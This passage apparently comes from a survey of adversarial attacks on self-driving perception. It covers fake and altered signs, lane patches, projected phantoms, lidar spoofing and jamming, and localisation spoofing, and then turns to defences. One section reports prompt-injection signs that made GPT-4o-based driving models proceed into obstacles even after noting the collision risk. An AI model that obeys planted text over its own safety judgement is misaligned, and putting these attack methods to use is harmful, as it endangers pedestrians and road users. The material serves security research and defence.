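Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on production cars, although their metric suggested that appearing attacks were more dangerous. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested appearing attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, guides an image generator to make pictures that people would take for an advertisement or street art but that a detector classifies as a particular sign. The picture could appear on a billboard, the back of a van or a shirt, so an attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign. The stop-sign T-shirt in Los Angeles was cruder, because people could recognise the sign too.

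In outdoor tests, DiffSign fooled research networks in 83.3% of frames on average. False 5 km/h signs worked in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The success rate for false stop signs fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night, which would still be enough to fool a car that needs to detect the sign only once.

The researchers then drove two production cars past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario. To keep spatial memorisation from affecting the results, they moved the car away after every run and made sure its memory was clear. In 97% of runs, the car displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, on its dashboard or central screen. The researchers counted this as success, and they don't report that either car braked. The rate was much higher than the 6.7% for hiding attacks, although the two studies used different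 patterns and perhaps different cars.

In simulation, a car stopped for the false DiffSign stop sign in all ten runs, but in none of the runs with three older types of false sign. The researchers attribute the difference to the distance at which the car detected the signs. It detected the DiffSign sign from up to 30 metres away, whereas one of the older signs worked only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

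DiffSign works partly because people and detectors rely on different features. Only 19% of people recognised generated stop signs that lacked the word "STOP", but the detector recognised them 82% of the time. The detector's rate fell to 62% when the octagonal shape was removed and to 69% when the red colour was removed.

The pictures were less successful as camouflage. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Most people would therefore find it odd, but they might not report it.

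### Rim patches and invisible light

Other researchers have recently tried to make alterations to real signs harder to notice. Patterns on a sign usually cover the number or symbol, where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the pattern to the rim and trained software to match it to the sign's colours and texture. Their best success rate was 90%, and printed versions worked from several distances and angles. But they tested networks that classify images of signs. A car's detector first has to find the sign in a street scene, so the 2017 objection still applies.

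*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses near-infrared light, which many camera sensors can detect but people can't see. A small spinning bar of lights in front of a sign produces a glowing shape in the camera image, which can make neural networks misclassify the sign. An attacker could switch the lights on for one chosen car and then off again, leaving little for a witness to notice. With the lights off, the networks classified the signs correctly in nearly every frame, so the bar itself did not cause the errors.

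Success varied a lot with distance. The table gives daytime results for a 30-centimetre-wide display showing a full circle, tested on two types of network, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt.

| Sign and network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
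| 30 km/h sign, ConvNeXt | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The effect on a real car would depend on how it stores sign labels. The networks usually misclassified the 30 km/h sign at a distance and classified it correctly up close. Wang and colleagues point out that a car that keeps the first label it stores would keep an early error, while a car that replaces earlier labels with later ones would end up with the label from the last few metres. ConvNeXt's errors on the 30 km/h sign could therefore mislead one car almost every time and another hardly ever. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule production cars follow.

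The method requires a camera without a filter that blocks infrared light. The shutter must also stay open for at least one full turn of the display to record the whole shape. A display that turns 50 times a second needs an exposure of 20 thousandths of a second, far longer than a camera uses in bright sunshine, so Kühr and colleagues rule out bright daylight. At night the full circle worked in at least 73% of frames at every distance, but a more complicated shape sometimes failed almost completely because the exposure was still too short. They tested only the networks, not a complete car.

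### Written text as an instruction

The attacks described so far make a network misclassify what it detects. A vision-language model can also read a sign correctly and then wrongly obey it. In this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, and the model treats the text as a command from its operator.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested false signs on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action, such as braking or turning left. In a typical scene, the car is stopped at a crossing while people walk across, and the correct answer is to brake. The researchers edited the image to include a sign with a short instruction to do something else.

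A plain sign often failed to change the driving model's behaviour. In one scene, the model followed a sign that said "Proceed" only after the sign's colours were changed. CHAI therefore searches for both wording and appearance. A language model proposes short phrases, and CHAI tests them on the driving model and uses the results to guide the next proposals. A second search then varies the colours. The attacker doesn't need the driving model's weights, but must be able to query the model and must know the instructions its operator gave it.

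The researchers tried two general-purpose models in DriveLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5. They also printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. The correct answer was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model chose to proceed. The DriveLM figures below are for images that the search had not used.

| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without a sign | With a sign |
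|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 looks more resistant, but in DriveLM it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign present, so it performed poorly without an attack. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to hijack because it is better at reading text. If so, engineers can't expect better vision alone to solve the problem.

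GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that it had detected the danger. In one robot test, it identified the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but chose to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the signs' high success rate. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand the instruction a car was following.

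These tests used a research system, a small robot and general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, so they don't show that a sign could send a commercial robotaxi into a crossing. In the robot test, the researchers scored the model's answers to photographs taken from the robot's position. Their closed-loop test used a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until the researchers added a sign to the other roof marking it as safe. It then landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

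A car can't ignore written text, because road workers direct traffic with handheld signs and crews put up temporary notices that aren't on any map. Burbano and colleagues also doubt that a car could check who wrote each sign, since anyone may have a legitimate reason to direct traffic in an emergency. They want the model to judge whether an instruction suits the situation.

Checking permission to proceed separately from physical safety would help. A worker's sign can give a car permission to go, but it is not evidence that a pedestrian has left the crossing. A separate program that receives no text and checks the planned path for obstacles could therefore block a dangerous instruction to proceed. A false instruction to stop could still hold a car in place, just as a cone does.

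## Altered lane markings, projected images and false obstacles

Misreading a lane line changes a car's steering, which leaves less time to correct the mistake than misreading a sign, which usually changes its speed. The car can also brake unnecessarily for a false obstacle, or crash because a real one is hidden from it.

### Road stickers and Tesla's Autopilot

Lane-centring software, a common form of driver assistance, detects the painted lines on each side of the car and steers a path midway between them, so anything that shifts the detected lines also shifts the car. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two ways of tampering with the lines, tested on a Tesla running 2018 software.

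The lab first tried to hide a real line. Its researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it altered images and see which lines it detected. Heavy changes around a line stopped the car from detecting it, but lighter ones had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones.

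A network that can complete a worn lane line from a few fragments may also mistake unrelated marks for a line. When the researchers put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, the Tesla treated them as a continuation of the line on its right and steered into the oncoming lane. The lab noted that the car used only its cameras to find the lane and did not check whether the lane ran the wrong way.

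InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports Tesla's reply that the scenario was not "realistic" and that the driver should take over if the car fails to recognise lanes. That fairly describes who is responsible in a driver-assistance car, but it assumes the driver has enough time to take over.

### How a tiny steering error adds up

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much time a driver would have to react to an attack on OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that works in more than 80 car models. The attack used a printed patch that looked like a dirty road repair and left the real lane lines visible. The patch made the software detect lines that curved to one side.

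One misread camera frame is almost harmless. In these tests, OpenPilot limits steering wheel movement to 1.25 degrees per frame. At 45 mph, that moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways in the 0.05 seconds before the next frame. The car must drift 735 millimetres to leave its lane on a highway, or 285 on a local road. At 0.3 millimetres a frame, the highway drift would take 2,450 frames, or about two minutes.

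But the steering wheel stays turned between frames, each new frame can turn it further, and the car keeps the sideways speed it has already gained. If every frame turns the wheel the same way by the maximum amount, the car moves about 0.3 × k² millimetres in the k-th frame. After n frames the total is

drift = 0.3 × (1² + 2² + … + n²) millimetres

| Frame | Time | Steering wheel angle | Sideways movement in this frame | Total drift |
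|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.25° | 0.3 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 6.25° | 7.5 mm | 17 mm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 12.5° | 30 mm | 116 mm |
| 14 | 0.7 s | 17.5° | 59 mm | 305 mm |
| 19 | 0.95 s | 23.75° | 108 mm | 741 mm |

The car leaves its lane in the 14th frame on a local road and in the 19th on a highway. The model is rough, since it assumes constant speed and an instant response to the steering, but it agrees well with the average time of about 0.9 seconds that Sato and colleagues found across local roads and highways.

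They compared that with 2.5 seconds, a standard figure for a driver's reaction time to a road hazard. A driver with both hands on the wheel might do better, because by the 19th frame the car would be swerving at almost half the acceleration of gravity. But even the 1.5-second reaction time in the research that Cruise cited would be too slow.

The patch has to keep working as the car drifts, which changes the camera's view of the patch. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's position after each frame and computed a pattern that would keep pulling the car the same way from each position. With the shortest patches they tried, these patterns worked in 66% of cases, while patterns computed for a single frame never worked. A plain white line painted across the same area worked in 2.5%. Keen Lab's stickers were even simpler, but they were at a junction with no real lines to override.

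The researchers used four test set-ups:

| Set-up | What was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives, 80 scenarios | The road images, with the patch added digitally | The car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios |
| Model road at one-twelfth scale | The printed patch and OpenPilot's camera | Steering of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | The OpenPilot software | The car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
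| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | The car, with false lane data fed into its software | The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs |

In the Camry, the forward collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never engaged. Without the false data, the car never hit the boxes.

No test combined a full-size patch with a moving car, because the researchers had no private test track and could not ethically put a patch on a public road. They also tested only OpenPilot, because Tesla's and General Motors' systems are closed. Patches computed for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. That would help an attacker, but the sign attacks that transferred well between research networks mostly failed on production cars. A robotaxi with a prior map also has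 a stored record of where the lane runs.

### People and roads that are only pictures

Camera software normally classifies anything with the outline and colours of a person as a person, so it can mistake a flat projected image for one. Nassi and colleagues tested this in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) on two driver-assistance products: a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, which is an add-on camera that warns the driver. A figure projected onto the road made the Tesla brake, and a projected road sign made the Mobileye device give a false alert.

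They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and the Tesla stopped in the road. As with the false signs in the previous section, one brief detection was enough to make the car react. A camera that records many frames a second will probably capture a sign that a person glancing at the billboard could easily miss.

Gupta and Passerone write that false speed limits on electronic displays could also make a car exceed the real limit. This would work only on a car that changes its speed in response to a detected sign without checking it against a map. In a similar but harmless attack in 2019, Keen Lab used a computed picture on a television screen to make a Tesla's camera-controlled wipers run on a dry windscreen.

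In the best-known test of this kind, in March 2025, Mark Rober, an engineer who makes YouTube videos, drove a Tesla Model Y towards a foam wall painted to look like the road beyond it. The Tesla, on Autopilot, went through the wall, while a test car with lidar stopped.

Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot and not Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised). They also pointed out that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact, but by then it was too late to stop, so this hardly affects the result. A more serious objection is that the video showed very few runs. Drivers also don't meet painted walls on ordinary roads, so the test is weak evidence about everyday safety, though it is a reasonable test of whether a camera system can detect a solid surface that looks like open road.

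Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A Model Y with Tesla's older computer did not react to the wall, and he had to brake. A Cybertruck with a newer computer and newer software stopped by itself. Both were driver-assistance vehicles, and again there were only a few runs, but the Cybertruck's result shows that cameras alone can be enough to detect the wall.

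Images from a moving camera can be used to distinguish a painted scene from a real one because objects in the two grow at different rates as the camera approaches. Suppose the wall is 40 metres ahead and includes a painted car that appears to be 100 metres away. After the Tesla has driven 10 metres, a real stationary car that started 100 metres away would look 11% larger (100 / 90 = 1.11), while the painted one looks 33% larger (40 / 30 = 1.33). At 40 mph the Tesla covers those 10 metres in just over half a second, and it can stop in about 20 of the remaining 30. The images therefore contain the information needed to detect the wall, but the network has to compare frames over time and give the mismatch more weight than a convincing picture of a road.

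### Adding points to a lidar scan

Lidar measures distance directly, so a painted image of a road isn't mistaken for a real one. But the sensor treats every pulse it receives as a reflection of one it sent out. Someone with a laser of the right wavelength can send false pulses, and the sensor will convert their arrival times into distances. Forming the shape of a car takes thousands of pulses, which must be timed precisely because an error of a billionth of a second moves a point by 15 centimetres.

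*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how earlier researchers replayed a lidar's own pulses to create false points, which always appeared further away than the attacker's device. Later attacks could place points closer to the car than the device, but at most about 200, while a nearby vehicle normally produces about 2,000. Researchers therefore looked for small clusters of points that exploited weaknesses in the detection software.

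In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) added more than 6,000 false points to a lidar's scan in shapes they chose, including a car and a person. This worked on only one of the nine lidar models they studied, the Velodyne VLP-16, which nearly all earlier research had used. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make it very hard to place a false point at a chosen distance. In the sensors with random timing, the typical placement error ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres.

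The researchers then calculated how often a false car would still fool detection software. They used a recorded street scene and a mathematical model of the attack, with no moving car. The table gives the results for one detector, PointPillars, trained on five datasets.

| Training data | Success with no random timing | Average success with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (Baidu's private data) | 88% | 10% |
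| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

Random timing therefore protected some versions of the detector well and others hardly at all. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could report a car from as few as ten points, which helps them find distant vehicles but makes them easy to fool with scattered noise. The test also favored the attacker by counting any detection that overlapped the intended position, however slightly, as a success. Today's fingerprints alone cut the success rate by only about 3% on average.

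### Removing a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Newer lidars resist attacks that remove real points less well. An attacker can flood the sensor with rapid pulses, which replace its true measurements with noise. Randomizing the timing of the lidar's own pulses gives little protection, because the attacker doesn't need to place any point precisely. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of attack can remove almost all the points across an 80-degree slice of the scan.

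The usual objection to laser attacks was that nobody could keep a laser aimed at a moving car. *You Can't See Me* (2022) described a removal attack that affected a single lidar and listed distance, speed and aiming as difficulties in using it on traffic. Its tests on a moving target reached only 5 km/h.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame much of this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025. A person drove a car with a roof lidar along a private road at up to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. The researchers tried one removal attack on a Livox Horizon lidar and a refined version on a Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprinting. The table shows detection without an attack and the attack's success rate at 60 km/h, which is how often the software failed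 to detect the pedestrian.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox: detected without attack | Livox: attack success | Hesai: detected without attack | Hesai: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

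In the Livox test, the pedestrian stayed almost completely hidden until the car was too close to stop. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack.

The Hesai result is harder to interpret because, between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases even without an attack. The 50% success rate at that range is therefore no evidence that the attack had any effect. The attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres, where the software otherwise always detected the pedestrian. The researchers attribute the weaker results at close range mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. Fingerprinting did make the attack harder, since in the laboratory the simpler removal method erased at most about 20% of the points on this type of sensor.

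Software did the driving only in the final tests, in which the researchers ran the Autoware research system on a small development vehicle with an older lidar. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under the removal attack it drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, false points formed a wall across the road, and the vehicle, driving at up to 15 km/h, stopped and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

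The fast car therefore had a human driver, and the automated one drove very slowly. The researchers tested no robotaxis, but before publishing they warned companies that use lidar in their automated cars. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malicious software inside the sensor, still argues that attacks from outside are hard to sustain against moving vehicles because they need precise aim and timing. After the 60 km/h tests, that objection is much stronger for adding false shapes than for removing real ones, which needs no precise timing on many sensors.

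*SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks affect driving, lists further conditions for a collision. The removal has to continue with little interruption at close range, and lidar has to outweigh the other sensors in the fused estimate. A Waymo also has cameras and radar, which the laser does not affect. Its extra lidars may help less than expected, because lidars on the same car tend to cover different areas to avoid interfering with each other.

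*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the points in a jammed scan become nearly random and keep no trace of the original scene, so software can't repair the scan from its points alone. Existing countermeasures, it adds, do not reliably prevent missed pedestrians. The paper therefore tries to reconstruct the scene from the full waveform, the sensor's record of the returning light before it is reduced to points. The noise from such an attack should be easy to notice, so a car could at least detect that its lidar had stopped working.

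Mirrors can also cause false lidar readings without emitting any light. A mirror redirects the pulse, but the sensor calculates the distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 10 metres away reflects a pulse onto a wall 15 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a point 25 metres away, behind the mirror. If the mirror reflects the pulse into the sky, the lidar records nothing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used this principle to add and remove obstacles in Autoware's perception, and tested the effects on driving in the CARLA simulator.

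### Fooling several sensors or cameras at once

Changing an object's shape can fool a camera and a lidar at once, because shape affects the data from both. Sensor fusion should make other tampering harder, since a printed pattern changes little in a lidar scan and a laser adds nothing to an ordinary camera image. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues altered the shapes of everyday objects such as traffic cones until software that combined the two sensors no longer detected them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and 3D-printed versions also worked on data from real sensors. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the object in every run.

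Another approach exploits a real object. A camera measures a car's direction well but its distance poorly. If someone adds false lidar points in the same direction but at another distance, the data from both sensors appear consistent with a car in the wrong place. Gupta and Passerone call this the frustum attack, after the cone-shaped space that a camera covers. Hallyburton and colleagues tried it on research software that used lidar alone and on software that combined lidar and camera data at several stages of processing. A simple check that both sensors detect something in the same direction would not catch the attack.

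Cars without lidar often combine several cameras' images into one bird's-eye view, which gives an attacker a single target. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a pattern that covers a whole car, because a small patch disappears from view as the angle changes. They simulated pairs of scenes, one with the car and one without, and adjusted the pattern until the features that the software computed for the scene with the car were close to those for the empty one. Many systems use the same kind of bird's-eye features, so the researchers hoped that a pattern computed on one would work on others.

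The researchers wrapped a full-size Audi in the printed pattern and photographed it from 150 combinations of distance and angle. Systems that had not been used to design the pattern missed the wrapped car in 51% of the cases where they detected it in normal paint.

The physical test measured only perception, using still images. If a car's software misses another vehicle in half of all frames, and the misses are independent, it will miss that vehicle in ten consecutive frames only about once in a thousand attempts. But a car following directly behind keeps nearly the same view, so the misses could come in long runs. Lidar would still detect the Audi's shape under the wrap.

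### Moving the car on its own map

An attacker can also shift the car's estimate of its own position while leaving every obstacle visible. An error of 30 centimetres is enough to put a car over the lane line on a local road.

Nagata and colleagues attacked lidar localisation. The position estimate depends on landmarks in many directions, but in an open area most of the useful ones may lie on one side. Suppose 220 matched points fix the car's sideways position and 200 of them are on a single building. If a laser hides the building, only 20 are left, and the random error in the estimate grows by a factor of √(220 / 20), or about 3.3. False points can cause a larger error if they form a wall in the wrong place, because they all pull the estimate the same way, as barriers shifted by a road crew do.

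The researchers tested the attack in simulation and on a small ground vehicle that had one lidar and no satellite or inertial data to check its readings against. The table shows the typical position error on the real vehicle with three localisation programs.

| Program | Points removed | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

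The first two programs match each scan to a map they build while driving, and the third uses a stored map. The stored map seems to have helped, but an error of 2.8 metres is still most of a lane's width. The paper's headline claim of errors above 4.2 metres holds only for removing points. In simulation, adding false points generally caused larger errors than removing real ones, but on the road the device could alter only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

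The effect depended heavily on location. In simulations, removing points produced an average error of less than half a metre where landmarks lay in many directions. The real test was also easier for an attacker than most city streets would be, because the researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which excluded distant landmarks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to places rich in landmarks by changing the false points over time. It reports tests on four localisation programs, in simulation and with real equipment, and describes a check that detected the resulting errors with more than 90% accuracy.

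Most self-driving cars estimate their position by combining lidar with other sources, including satellite signals, which an attacker can imitate by radio. *Drift with Devil* (2020) found that this combination can also fail. Normally a false satellite position has little effect, because the software gives more weight to the more certain source. If lidar has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the satellite position has one of 30, the satellite position gets a weight of 5² / (5² + 30²), or about 3%, so a false shift of 1 metre moves the estimate by about 3 centimetres.

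But lidar positioning is sometimes less precise, for example on a road with few landmarks. If its standard deviation rises to 60 centimetres, the weight given to the satellite position rises to 80% and the same false shift moves the estimate by 80 centimetres. When lidar recovers, its correct position is far from the estimate, so software that discards outliers may reject it and keep following the false satellite signal. In an attack called FusionRipper, the attacker watches for such a moment and then increases the shift.

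On recorded sensor data from real drives, the attack could push the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Nobody tried it on a moving self-driving car. A system's exposure also depends on how much it relies on satellite positioning. Cheng and colleagues' trucks use satellites only to find their initial position, so the attack would have little effect on them once they were under way.

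## Defences, and the conflict between trusting the map and trusting the sensors

Fooling a detector is not enough to cause a crash. Tracking software keeps a record of objects through short gaps in detection, other sensors may detect what the camera misses, and the planner leaves some extra distance. Most attack research doesn't test these protections. *SoK* reviews 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four of them against software that combines several sensors.

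### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often a car runs a stop sign that has been altered to hide it from the car's detector. They printed signs using published attacks, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, with its software missing the sign at the measured rates.

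The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average and 71% at most. But wherever the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, it also stopped for every altered one.

Tracking explains most of this. With settings from Baidu's Apollo software, a tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If the detector misses the sign with probability m in each frame, and the misses are independent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is m⁶.

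| Frames in which the detector misses the sign | Chance of six misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 74% |

One attack made the detector miss the sign in 62% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 10% at 15 to 20 metres. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, so it found the sign in time.

The result depends on hard braking. From 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. With the gentler braking, one of the same attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentle braking protects the driver behind, so a car needs to brake gently in normal driving but hard when a sign appears late.

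Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that decide whether the car stops.

| Attack and detector | Frames in which the sign was hidden, before and after | Runs in which the car ran the sign, after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 10% at 25 mph (after a further change), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

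A moderate increase in the attack's success against the detector therefore took the car from always stopping to usually not stopping. As with signs held in memory, whether the attack works over a few metres of road matters far more than the overall share of frames in which it works.

Tracking also protected pedestrians less well than it protected signs. An older attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without being redesigned. Most of these collisions happened at the higher speeds, and at 35 mph the car hit the pedestrian in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. The simulated car relied only on a camera to detect people. Lidar would help detect them, but it is much less useful for reading signs.

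### Attacks on complete driving systems

In a closed-loop test, an attack has to keep working as the car reacts and moves. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three open-source driving programs in the CARLA simulator and found that a computed patch on the road stopped all three.

Steering attacks were much harder. In two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the direction the neural network proposed, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs compare that direction with the next GPS waypoint on the route and follow the waypoint if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the patch steered the car out of its lane. The attack still failed against NEAT, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands.

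The waypoint rule checks the car's direction but not whether it has a good reason to stop, which probably explains why the stopping attacks worked. It also relies on a correct satellite position, which an attacker can falsify.

Some attackers may want to divert a car rather than crash it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to lead a car to a different destination while it drove normally. A vehicle in front carried a screen on its back, and the picture changed according to how the victim car was steering. In simulation, the attack diverted each of two driving programs on 34 of 39 routes. It worked on 25 of 26 attempts with one junction and 20 of 26 with three.

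In a smaller sample of hijacked drives, the car ran no red lights, though it failed to make a second stop at two of five stop signs. A monitor that looks for collisions or sharp steering would detect little. Comparing the car's position with its intended route should reveal the diversion at the first wrong turn, and the researchers recommend checks of this kind.

One of the two hijacked programs was TCP, whose waypoint rule had defeated the steering attacks in Wong and colleagues' test. The two teams used different versions of TCP, which may explain why their results disagree. Sun and colleagues also steered a small model car indoors with pictures on a phone, but they did not hijack a full-size vehicle.

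In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras. They simulated electrical interference, ghost objects added digitally, and sound waves that blur the image by shaking the camera's stabiliser. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

When every frame was blurred, the driving program Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13. When only every eleventh frame was blurred, or about two a second, it completed the route but scored 36. The formula multiplies the score by 0.6 for each vehicle hit, so a score of 36 means it hit two. A second program, Interfuser, scored 70 under the same intermittent blur, which means it ran one red light.

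Interfuser has a safety controller that limits risky actions, and Sahu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to it. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, even without an attack. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the interference attacks, higher than its score without an attack. These comparisons are rough because all the tests used one 1,130-metre route.

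Driving programs built on vision-language models have shown similar weaknesses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put computed patterns on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. Three models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the patterns. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, so a filter that ignores brief errors would not remove them. The study scored the models' recommended actions and did not measure whether they would cause crashes.

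*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks on the planned path in a closed loop, where the car's actions affect what happens next. These attacks succeeded in 72% of cases against the reasoning model Alpamayo1 and 48% against its successor, Alpamayo1.5. However, the newer model was more vulnerable to an attack that slowed its reasoning.

### Training, filtering and masking

The most direct defence is to train a network on attacked images. For each training image, a program searches for the alteration that does the most harm, and the network then learns to give the right answer anyway:

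minimise over w: Σᵢ max J( f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

Here w stands for the network's weights, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its correct label. J measures the error, and the maximum is taken over every alteration δ within a chosen limit. The training does not guarantee protection against alterations outside that limit. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), this kind of training barely reduced the success of an attack that uses fluorescent patterns on road signs.

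Training on dangerous traffic has had clearer benefits. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training on staged near-collisions cut closed-loop crash rates from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another, DiffusionDrive. Another set of training scenes gave DiffusionDrive the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test, in which nothing reacts to the car, but left its closed-loop crash rate at 38.8%. Choosing training data by the open-loop score would therefore have produced a planner that crashed more often in closed-loop tests.

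The staged scenes contained risky driving by others rather than altered images, so they may not help against a computed pattern. In *Off the Rails* (2026), DiffusionDrive left too little time to avoid a collision in 4.9% of cases, and a single patch raised that share to 22.8%.

Filters are meant to clean the image before the network processes it. Sun and colleagues tested one that smooths areas with unusually sharp detail, which computed patterns often have. It added only about 11 milliseconds per frame and reduced successful hijackings from 13 of 14 routes to 9. But in the four additional attacks that failed, the car had already followed the attacker's route for 98% to 99% of the way. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that attackers who knew the network could easily defeat most defences of this type.

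Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If some line separates a patch from most of a pedestrian, the detector gets at least one image that shows most of the pedestrian and none of the patch. The program keeps any object found in this way.

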